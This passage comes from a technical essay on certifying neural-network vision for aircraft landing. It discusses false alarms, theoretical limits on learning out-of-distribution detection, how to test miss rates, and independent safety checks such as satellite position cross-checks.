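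Suppose the monitor also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary flights. About ten out of eleven alarms would then be false, and pilots might learn to ignore them. In an automatic landing, each false alarm could cause a go-around, which burns fuel and adds traffic near the airport.

A false-alarm rate that looks low per image can produce many false alarms per approach. At a rate of 1%, an approach with 900 images has nine false alarms on average. Waiting for several rejections in a row helps little if false alarms, like the network's errors, persist from image to image, and it delays the response to a real problem.

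### Whether a monitor can learn what is unfamiliar

Fang and colleagues examine whether a method trained only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if the error approaches the lowest possible value as the training data grow, for every combination of sources under consideration. They prove that detection is not learnable without restrictions on the sources.

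The difficulty is easiest to see when familiar and unfamiliar sources overlap. Suppose that some hazy images could come from either, and let α be the unfamiliar share of images in service. The monitor's error rate is

(1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate

The training data contain no information about α, so the monitor's two rates can't depend on it. The monitor's error rate therefore changes linearly with α. The lowest possible error rate is zero when α is 0 or 1, because a monitor could then accept everything or reject everything. In between, it is above zero because no monitor can sort the hazy images correctly, so a straight line can't match it at every α.

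Even without the overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but so many are possible that the result doesn't guarantee success with any practical amount of data. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC. Both papers find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ in content and style, and both conclude that one method shouldn't be expected to work everywhere.

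Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give more favourable conditions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. If every unfamiliar image differs from every familiar one by more than a fixed distance τ, a monitor can accept any image within τ of a training image and reject the rest. This monitor never accepts an unfamiliar image, and its false alarms become rarer as training images fill the domain. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results when the probability density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar images is smooth enough, and suggest that real data may have such properties.

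For runway images, τ would have to be very small, because a dangerous difference can be as slight as a displaced threshold marking. The team would then need an enormous number of training images to avoid rejecting ordinary approaches. It would also have to justify τ without having seen the unfamiliar images.

### Testing against the unknown

The miss rate m is an average over a distribution of unfamiliar inputs, so the 30,000 test cases must be a sample from that distribution. A team that tested the image monitor mostly on noise would conclude that it works almost perfectly. But if 1% of unfamiliar images in service had medium frosted blur and the monitor behaved as it did in the study, the wrong answers it accepted on those images alone would make up 0.33% of all unfamiliar cases, 33 times the 10⁻⁴ allowance.

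The team could add a second monitor for conditions missing from the first monitor's tests, but it too would have to be tested on a representative sample of those conditions. Estimating a monitor's miss rate requires knowing what lies outside the operating distribution, which is usually harder than knowing the distribution itself, as the network's bound requires.

Supporters of monitoring can argue that a monitor only has to detect specified hazards, such as a dirty lens, a failed camera or fog below the permitted visibility. Each hazard has its own frequency and miss rate. If a dirty lens occurs on one flight in 100,000 and is allotted a tenth of the 10⁻⁷ allowance under the safety assessment, the monitor can miss at most one case in 1,000. Showing this takes about 3,000 independent cases. Engineers can produce them by dirtying lenses on the ground, but they also have to show that the dirt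 they use resembles what collects in service.

A monitor can also be independent of the network. A satellite position check can reject wrong guidance whether the cause is a river, a dirty lens or an ordinary network error. Cima and colleagues describe an automatic taxiing system with such safeguards. It can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial positions show it too far from the centre line, or if the output of a conventional vision program conflicts with the network's. It also has an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar images, but its developers don't trust the autoencoder to enforce safety.

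This reply is convincing for hazards that engineers can name and reproduce. For hazards that nobody has listed, the team can't claim any detection, so m is 1. Together, these unlisted hazards would have to affect fewer than one flight in 10 million, unless an independent check catches the errors they cause.
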